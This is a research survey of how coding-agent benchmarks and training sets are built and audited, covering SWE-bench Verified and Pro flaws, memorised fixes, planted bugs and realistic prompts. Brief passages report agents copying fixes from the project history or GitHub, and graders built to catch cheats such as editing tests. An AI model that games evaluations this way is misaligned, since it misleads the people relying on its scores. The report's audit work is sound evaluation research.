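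Some problems go unsolved because their tests reject correct fixes, not because they are hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks mined from GitHub. Two language models looked for tests that required something neither the issue nor the project specified. A suspected fault counted only if the test, when run, rejected a reasonable alternative fix. In a sample of 512 tasks, a small model failed 77 in all eight attempts, and 74% of those had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one missing sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

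Removing every task a model can't solve therefore removes many broken tasks along with the hard ones. In this sample, it would still have left in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved.

### Rewriting familiar problems

In *EvoEval* (2024), Xia, Deng and Zhang had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems, for example by making them harder or combining them. The scores of 51 models fell by 39% on average, and the drops varied enough to change the models' ranking. The newer InfoSynth results show that rewriting doesn't always lower scores.

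| Model | MBPP | MBPP, mixed variants | MBPP, hard variants | LeetCode | LeetCode, mixed variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 46% | 30% | 12% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 65% | 57% | 31% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 70% | 63% | 39% | 48% |

All three models did better on the LeetCode variants than on the originals. This would be expected, since the filter kept only the one-sixth of variants that GPT-4o could solve. Weak tests may also have raised their scores, since each variant has only about eight tests.

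With MBPP seeds, the mixed variants did not change o4-mini's score but lowered the small Qwen model's by 15 points, and the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 24. Qwen may have seen MBPP problems in training, or it may cope less well with slightly harder problems. Testing which explanation is right would require new problems that people had matched to MBPP for difficulty. Researchers have done this for school mathematics, where Garg and colleagues cite score drops of up to 8%.

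The differences between columns are more reliable than the scores themselves. On a 378-problem subset of MBPP, the best model that Sharifloo and colleagues tested solved 98%, so o4-mini's 70% suggests that the prompts or the grading in this study lowered every model's score.

The choice of pipeline also affects the ranking. Garg and colleagues ran four models on samples from five sets of machine-made problems, all with LeetCode-based seeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on AutoCodeBench, with 78%, and last on InfoSynth, with 42%. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on KodCode and last on OpenCodeInstruct. Some of these reversals may be due to chance or faulty items, but a model's rank on one machine-made set is a poor guide to its rank on another.

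### Does a model do better on its own items?

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *DevBench*, a benchmark of 1,800 code-completion tasks, about a third each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They ran nine newer models, including several from the same three families. In a regression that controlled for overall ability and task type, models had no significant advantage on tasks from their own family. The models' rankings were also nearly the same on all three subsets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91.

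This is reassuring about model families, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is tested on items it generated. The generators were at least a generation older than the tested models. Human reviewers had also removed items that looked too much like textbook code, which may have removed some of each generator's typical patterns.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, make a more direct comparison, although they weren't studying self-preference. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini to plant bugs in the same files, then had four models try to fix the bugs. The table shows how many the models fixed.

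| Model fixing the bugs | DeepSeek's bugs | GPT's bugs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64% | 67% |

GLM and Qwen found the two sets about equally hard, but DeepSeek did 5 points better on its own bugs, and GPT did 20 points better on its own. When the models created bugs by rewriting functions from their descriptions, each did 7 points better on its own bugs.

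These results suggest that a model repairs its own mistakes more easily, but differences between bug reports could account for some of the advantage. Chen and colleagues never let a model work from a bug report it had written itself, so different models may have received different reports of the same bug.

### Extra tests for human-written problems

Models can also add tests to problems that people wrote, which is easier than inventing a whole problem. In EvalPlus, the 2023 project behind HumanEval+, ChatGPT generated inputs for each HumanEval problem, and a program altered them to produce many more. A checked reference solution, rather than ChatGPT, produced the correct outputs. These tests cut models' HumanEval scores by as much as 19 to 29%.

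Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to SWE-Gym. They collected 1,854 different patches that a small model had written and that passed the original tests. They then looked for inputs on which the original code and the human fix behaved the same way but the model's patch behaved differently. Such an input shows that the patch has broken something that used to work. By this standard, 26% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37% had no confirmed counterexample, but the two models judging the patches did not both call them correct.

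The counterexamples became 493 new tests, which caught about a quarter of the false accepts. The true rate of false accepts is probably higher than 26%, because this method misses patches that break nothing but only partly fix the reported problem.

### Planting bugs in real projects

SWE-smith adds bugs to working software projects. An agent installs each project and gets its tests running, and a person checks the result. Yang and colleagues then create candidate bugs in several ways and keep those that make at least one previously passing test fail. A language model writes a report for each bug from the change, one of the failing tests and the error output.

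The table compares four ways of making a bug. The last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on 507 successful fixes for that row's kind of bug.

| How the bug arises | Attempts that break a test | Median lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug in a function | 56% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35% | 24 | 8.8% |
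| A program makes a random edit, such as deleting a condition | 40% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 34% | 14 | 9.2% |

Deliberate bugs were the least useful for training. The other three kinds were about equally useful, given margins of error of nearly 2 points, so training on random edits by a simple program helped the model about as much as training on reversals of real changes.

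*SWE-rebench* (2025) continually collects recent issues from GitHub and runs every model with the same prompts and agent scaffold. In these tasks, a user reported a problem, usually without knowing its cause, and a developer fixed it. In SWE-smith, by contrast, the report's writer has seen the cause and includes code that reproduces the failure.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) studied one agent's results on 45,769 tasks from these two collections, but it pooled them and did not compare their solve rates. The closest comparison is in *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), which compares SWE-smith with R2E-Gym, a collection that recreates old bugs by reverting real commits. The table also includes SWE-bench Verified and two kinds of bug that Claude Sonnet 4 made for *BugPilot*. All scores come from the same agent scaffold.

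| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 67% | 29% | 66% |
| Reverted real commits (R2E-Gym) | 64% | 33% | 69% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 29% | 78% |
| An agent breaks the project on purpose | 55% | 13% | 68% |
| An agent adds a feature and breaks something by accident | 41% | 19% | 53% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, SWE-smith bugs were about as hard as either kind of real bug. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher on SWE-smith than on reverted commits. The accidental bugs were much harder for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, probably because the changes that caused them were larger, touching 4.2 files on average compared with 1.2 in SWE-smith.

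Al-Haque and Johnson's results support this explanation. The tasks their agent failed tended to need many edits, far apart, in large projects, while the wording of the report made little difference. Al-Haque and Johnson probably overestimate how well such features predict failure. Tasks from the same project appeared in both the training and test data, so their prediction model could have learned which projects the agent did badly on.

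Claude had no advantage on the bugs it made itself. GPT-5 beat it by 12 to 13 points on those, but by only 5 points on reverted commits. Bugs that a model introduces by accident may be unusually hard for it to find, because it already missed them when writing the code.

In newer experiments, Chen and colleagues planted bugs in the same files that the SWE-bench Verified issues concern. The planted bugs were much harder to fix than the real ones. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 94% of the real issues but only 45 to 59% of the bugs that general-purpose models had planted by inserting errors or rewriting functions. The other three models also did better on the real issues. Differences between projects can't explain the gap, because the files were the same, but leaked answers could, since the real fixes have been public for years. People had also checked that the real issues were clear, whereas the planted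 bugs came with automatically generated reports that may have left out something the tests required.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, to turn correct code into buggy code. Three engineers compared the model's bugs with real ones and judged the model's bug more likely to occur in practice 56% of the time. Because the real bugs had already occurred in practice, this result shows that the model's bugs look plausible, not that they are typical.

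### Training on planted and real bugs

Training on planted bugs can improve a model's performance on real issues. Training on SWE-smith issues raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 7% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified. It is hard to say whether real bugs would have helped more, because most comparisons also change the agent scaffold or the model that supplies the example solutions.

Sonwane and colleagues started each time with the same 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 49.9% after training on a mixture of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, and added about 1,200 more solutions from a single source. The score rose to 50.7% with reverted real commits, 50.5% with SWE-smith bugs and 51.9% with accidental bugs, and did not change with deliberate bugs. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, these differences are too small to show that one source is better. With a 14-billion-parameter model, adding the accidental bugs lowered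 the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

Training on real code changes doesn't guarantee broader skill. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) tested models on SWT-Bench, where a model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. The 32-billion-parameter models trained on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, which both use real changes, did worse than before that training.

### Where made-to-order items help

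Items made by language models are most useful when a researcher needs to vary one thing and hold the rest constant. CRUXEval, for example, tests only the skill of predicting what code does. Code Llama wrote its short functions, and the answers came from running them. Although the functions are machine-made, CRUXEval scores predicted later success on SWE-bench Verified better than HumanEval or LiveCodeBench scores did in Yu and colleagues' comparison of ten base models.

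Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) also show the benefit of controlled examples in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They tried to detect correct code from a model's internal activity. They ran the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, recorded the difference in its activity, and extracted the main direction of these differences. They then scored new code by how far the model's activity lay along that direction. The example pairs came either from BigCodeBench, the benchmark they tested on, or from 20 tasks for which a Llama model had written both the right and the wrong solutions.

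The table shows how often the method chose a correct answer on BigCodeBench. In one test it chose among four solutions from different sources, and in the other among ten of the model's own attempts.

| Model | Four solutions, BigCodeBench examples | Four solutions, synthetic examples | Own attempts, BigCodeBench examples | Own attempts, synthetic examples | Own attempts, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
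| Mistral 7B | 51% | 33% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54% | 12% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 50% | 22% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 56% | 31% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With four solutions, examples from BigCodeBench worked far better than synthetic ones for every model, and two models did worse than chance (27.5%) with the synthetic examples. With the model's own attempts, the BigCodeBench examples did worse than random choice for all four models, and the synthetic examples did best for Mistral and OpenCoder.

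The reversal may be due to who wrote the solutions. In the BigCodeBench examples, the right solution was always the benchmark's reference and the wrong one always came from another language model. The method could have learned to recognise the style of the reference solutions, which would help with the four-way choice but not when one model wrote every candidate. The synthetic pairs had a single author, so the method could not have learned this from them. However, the figures for the models' own attempts are small. Mistral's 1.4% and 5.7% are 5 and 21 tasks out of 367, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

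Synthetic items can also replace real code that cannot be published. Kumarappan and colleagues had records of more than a billion uses of code-completion tools but could not release users' code. They drew a sample that favoured suggestions developers had rejected or heavily edited, labelled 3,000 of them by hand, and grouped the difficulties into six categories. Models then wrote new tasks for each category. In one task, a class manages subscriptions, and the missing code must resume a paused subscription only after a waiting period, using the class's existing function for recording changes.

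The best of the nine models solved 43.5% of the tasks. This figure doesn't estimate how often completion tools succeed in daily use, because the sample favoured difficult cases and included the same number of tasks for every language and category. The equal numbers make it easier to see where models differ. On tasks that require complicated syntax, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 51% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, although DeepSeek did very well at extending patterns in existing code.

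## Real GitHub issues: the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-smith and BugPilot both used scores on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of real GitHub issues, to evaluate their training data. The issues are realistic tasks, since users needed the fixes and the projects accepted them, but audits since 2025 have found that the benchmark fails many correct answers and passes many wrong ones, and that models have memorized some of the fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation about five months later.

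### How an issue becomes a task

On GitHub, a user reports a problem in an issue. A developer then proposes a fix in a pull request, a set of code changes that the project's maintainers review before they accept it. SWE-bench collected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, it restored the project to its state just before the fix.

The developer's change serves as the gold patch, the reference solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests used to grade a model's attempt. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the attempt fixes the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the attempt breaks something else. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its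 attempt must pass every test in both groups.

The fail-to-pass tests are the weak point, because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion that the issue doesn't record. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning whose exact wording nobody could work out from the issue.

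In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI removed a task if any developer rated it 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It drew the 500 Verified tasks from the roughly 540 that remained.

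GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the full SWE-bench. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

Most of the remaining tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

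### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

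Auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they reviewed. In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

An example of the first flaw comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that its diagrams of a program's classes ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the test file imports that function by name. A model that fixes the diagrams but calls its function something else will fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

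A task from SymPy, an algebra library, shows the second flaw. The original pull request fixed three problems with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. This is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would be only about 14 tasks below it.

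Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, although Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. Reviewers evidently disagree about how much a model should be able to infer from a project's conventions. OpenAI's estimate deserves more weight because OpenAI used a larger sample and had at least six reviewers for each task.

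The 2024 screeners probably missed so many flaws because it is hard to foresee every valid fix that a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could compare the tests with 64 attempts at each task.

### Fixes that models remember

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, so 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling. One of these tasks is a change to Django. Its tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would probably check for new behaviour.

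A programmer who had read Django's release notes would have had the same advantage. But a task like this mainly measures whether a model's training data described the fix. A model with better coding skills that had not memorized the release notes would probably fail.

OpenAI also tested directly for such memorization. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had it question OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce a fix or specific task text for at least some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's ID, described a bug in Django's username check and the exact change that fixed it. Claude quoted, word for word, a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library.

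The example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. The question included most of the issue's title, which said that a function shouldn't query the database when the user name is missing. A good programmer could have guessed much of the two-line fix from that, though probably not its extra check for a missing password. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports results for ten models from 2024 and 2025. Each model received a project's name and an issue, but no code, and had to say which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on Verified and 53% on issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

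Some issues name the file, so the researchers also reported accuracy excluding issues that contained file paths or import statements. With those excluded, o3 scored 70% on Verified, 63% on other SWE-bench tasks, 50% on more recent issues from the same projects and 47% on the other projects.

Models may also find the right file through general knowledge of the projects rather than by remembering specific fixes, since someone who knows Django well can often tell which file is responsible for a bug. The screeners also chose the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which may make the file easier to guess. General knowledge less easily explains why accuracy was lower on recent issues from the same projects, although those issues may have been harder.

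In another experiment, the models received the code just before each section that the gold patch changed and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 12 to 32% of Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues treat this as direct evidence of memorisation. But many of the fixes are only a few lines long, and without the same experiment on unseen code, it is hard to say how many matches were lucky guesses.

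In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects to measure how much familiarity with them raises models' scores. They renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug without changing how the code behaved. Across the 500 Verified tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 6.0 points, GPT-5.1 lost 8.4 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2. Renaming had the largest effect.

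Odd names could make any code harder to work with, whether or not a model has seen it before. The researchers checked this by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that odd names alone do little harm, but the sample is small. On Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, and chance could mask a difference that small. The results suggest that familiarity adds several points to a Verified score but doesn't account for most of it, since DeepSeek still solved 66.8% of the disguised tasks.

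### Wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's February audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such tests by examining fixes that had passed. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the gold patch and the agents' fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to find out why.

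In one task, a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, has to handle missing values in either of its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing values. One agent's fix passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values.

The researchers found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, as well as faults in the program that reads the test results. Django's logs sometimes split a test's name and result across two lines, and the program then recorded a description as the name. Such mistakes affected 54% of the Verified tasks but changed the verdict on only 79 fixes. Correcting both problems exposed 169 wrong fixes and changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard, but it lowered the top score only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

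*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, found many more false accepts. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong versions of each gold patch, and new tests to catch the ones that passed. Of 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 highest-ranked agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the enlarged tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

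Some of those rejections may be unfair. The researchers found that their new tests matched the gold patch too closely in 53 tasks and rewrote those tests. Without those tasks, 15.2% of fixes are rejected.

Their main example is also debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way, and 25 fixes failed because they didn't convert a numeric password to text. The original developer's fix converted it, but the issue as printed doesn't mention numeric passwords. OpenAI's engineers might have counted such a test as checking for unmentioned behaviour.

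The two studies also got different results with UTBoost's tests, which caught errors in 26 tasks in the original study but in only 10 on the newer agents' fixes. The newer agents may not make some of the mistakes the older ones did.

False accepts and false rejects could roughly cancel out in a total score. The top agent's score fell by 16.6 points under the stricter tests, and the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed are worth up to 16.4 points. But the effect on each agent depends on how many of its wrong fixes the tests accept and how many of its correct fixes they reject, so the errors can change the ranking even when the average score looks plausible. A project's maintainers may also reject a correct fix for other reasons, which the research organisation METR has studied separately.

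### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The fixes are much larger than in Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code under the same terms. In its February probes, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

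The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which at first looked much harder than Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of Pro's public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts.

OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task. The table shows what their verdicts imply for a score of 80.3%.

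| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum passed among the broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Minimum contribution to the score | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |

A model that solved every sound task would still need to solve at least 56 of the broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count, to reach 80.3%. So at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must come from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken, and more if the model failed any sound tasks.

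Some of these passes come from tests that check too little, because an incomplete fix can satisfy them. The agents chose this as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Even if the model passed all of those, about 4 to 5 points would still have to come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. These flaws make a task harder to pass, but a model might still succeed if it guesses or has memorized what the developers did. The reviewers may also have been too harsh, and some of these tasks may have been solvable.

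In some set-ups, a model could look up the answer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could read the fix in the project's stored history or download the corrected code from GitHub. The center hid the history and blocked GitHub before running its own tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

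The score also depends on the agent scaffold. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% with a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. A rise in the best published score may therefore reflect better scaffolds as well as better models.

Pro's tests also seem to accept many wrong fixes. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 tasks, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the fall is larger than it would be across the whole benchmark. Still, there is no sign that Pro's harder tasks have better tests.

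OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It blames the way these benchmarks reuse material from open-source projects, where issues, fixes and tests come out of long discussions and don't always form a self-contained task.

### Can OpenAI judge its own yardstick?

OpenAI sells models that are scored on these benchmarks, so it could benefit from discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. It also chose which tasks to review, using the failures of its o3 model for Verified and its screening system for Pro.

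Both audits were embarrassing for OpenAI because it had led the screening for Verified and recommended Pro. It also published evidence that its own model remembered fixes. Outside researchers have found the same kinds of fault in Verified, though they disagree about how common these faults are. The pylint and SymPy examples are easy to check because the issues and tests are public.

SWE-bench's creators helped create Verified in response to the earlier criticism, and two of them co-wrote its announcement. Neither 2026 audit includes a response from them or from Scale AI.

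Many others have a commercial interest in the results. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard up to September 2025, 74 of them from companies. A publicly traded company had the highest score at the time, 76.8%.

### Tasks from experts and private companies

After the second audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents one from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. It has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. For each task, an engineer who knows the project wrote a request for a new change, along with a solution and a set of checks. The solutions are unpublished, and 76 of the tasks are private.

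The median request is only 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines. By comparison, Brand and Denain report averages of 5 and 14 changed lines for the two easiest groups of Verified tasks, which make up about 90% of that benchmark.

Toptal's engineers also tested the graders. Each grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged project zero. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different correct solution. This check should catch problems like the function name in the Pylint task. For 30 tasks, the grader had to reject a deliberate cheat, such as a solution that edits the tests.

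A solution can earn partial credit, but missing an essential requirement limits its score. The table shows the average score and the share of runs with full marks. The second measure is closer to pass@1. The last column gives pass@1 on Real-SWE, a smaller benchmark of tasks from private company code.

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average score | ExpertCrowd-SWE, full marks | Real-SWE, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
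| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 23.8% |

The gap between the top two models on ExpertCrowd-SWE could be due to chance. The low scores don't measure how often these models would fail at ordinary work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard. They also replaced 84 runs that reached a step or length limit instead of counting them as failures, which may have helped Gemini and Opus in particular.

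*DeepSWE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview model, takes a similar approach. It has 113 original tasks from 91 projects and hand-written checks, but it gives no partial credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it. With 113 tasks, the standard error of such a score is about 4 points, so the four scores are too close to rank the models reliably. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third on DeepSWE but sixth of seven on ExpertCrowd-SWE, with 32.5%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as evidence that ExpertCrowd-SWE, their own benchmark, separates models better, but they are comparing it with a competitor, and the two benchmarks differ in tasks, grading and scaffolds.

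Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks taken from code that was never public, which the company licensed from businesses. (The research paper *RealSWE* is a different work.) In one task, an agent must repair a billing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The repair involves two versions of an outside tax service and a separate ledger.

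Each model attempted each of the ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%) and GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%). Repeated runs can't make up for the small number of tasks, since one task can change a score by 10 points. Fable's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model, especially as GPT-6 Astra was 17 points ahead on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Seven of the eight models ran in their own developer's agent scaffold, so the scores partly reflect the scaffolds.

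Toptal benefits if AI companies decide they need engineers to write benchmarks, and Specific Labs benefits if those companies decide they need private code. Keeping tasks private protects them from leaks but makes them hard for outsiders to audit. Anyone can inspect the Pylint test that rejects correct fixes, but only 24 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks are public, and the code behind Real-SWE belongs to the companies that licensed it.

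## From tidy issue reports to ordinary requests and team work

The SWE-bench audits dealt with unfair tests and fixes that models had memorized. The wording of the tasks is a separate problem, because few developers write to a coding assistant the way they write to the maintainers of an open-source project. In 2026, researchers measured the effect of wording by changing the requests in existing benchmark tasks but not the code or tests. Others spread the requirements over a conversation or among simulated colleagues.

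### What developers type

A GitHub issue about a hypothetical bug in a shop's order system might read: "`search_orders()` returns cancelled orders when no status is selected (version 4.2, Python 3.12). To reproduce, cancel an order and search with the filter blank. Cancelled orders should appear only when the user selects that status." A developer at the shop might type: "search is showing cancelled orders, fix it".

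The issue and the short request describe the same fault. But a model given only the short request could reasonably remove cancelled orders from every search, even when someone is looking for them. A test based on the issue would reject that fix.

Real examples of such requests come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a growing public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers opt in by installing Entire.io, a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the resulting code changes. By September 2026, it had more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public GitHub repositories. These developers all volunteered and work on public code, so programmers inside companies may write requests differently.

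*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these requests with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It started from an earlier version of *SWE-chat* with about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts. The researchers kept only the first request in each session, then removed small talk, text from other tools and anything that wasn't a programming task, which left 718 prompts.

GPT-5.4 sorted the text of bug reports into five predefined categories: the observed problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, the software environment, and everything else, such as links and dates. It sorted the text of feature requests into three: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and everything else.

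In 88% of the real prompts, the developer stated only the problem or the feature, sometimes with a few items from the "everything else" category. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. The style also differed, with 87% of the real prompts written casually and 94% of the benchmark tasks written formally.

### The same tasks with less information

To build RealSWE, Kim and colleagues took 1,229 tasks from the two benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 assign each sentence to a category. They kept the 403 tasks that had at least one sentence in every category, so that they could remove any part they chose. GPT-5.4 reworded each task in a casual style but left code, error messages and file paths intact. Another model checked the results and rejected 22 tasks, and two people checked samples of 100 items from each stage.

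The remaining 381 "families" consist of 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The versions in a family share the same code and gold patch, and differ only in what the request includes and how it is phrased. For the main comparison, the researchers chose one version per family so that the overall mix matched that of SWE-chat. About three quarters of the chosen versions state only the problem or feature, and the rest include more.

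Seven models tried the original and the realistic versions three times each, with the same simple agent scaffold. The table shows the average share of tasks solved and how many points each model lost on the two kinds of task.

| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests | Loss on bug fixes | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 9.2 | 4.1 |
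| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Scores fell by 6.4 points on average. The gap between the strongest and weakest models narrowed from 19.8 to 15.8 points, mostly because the same percentage drop takes more points off a higher score. If both models had lost the average 13.6% of their original scores, the gap would have shrunk to 17.1 points.

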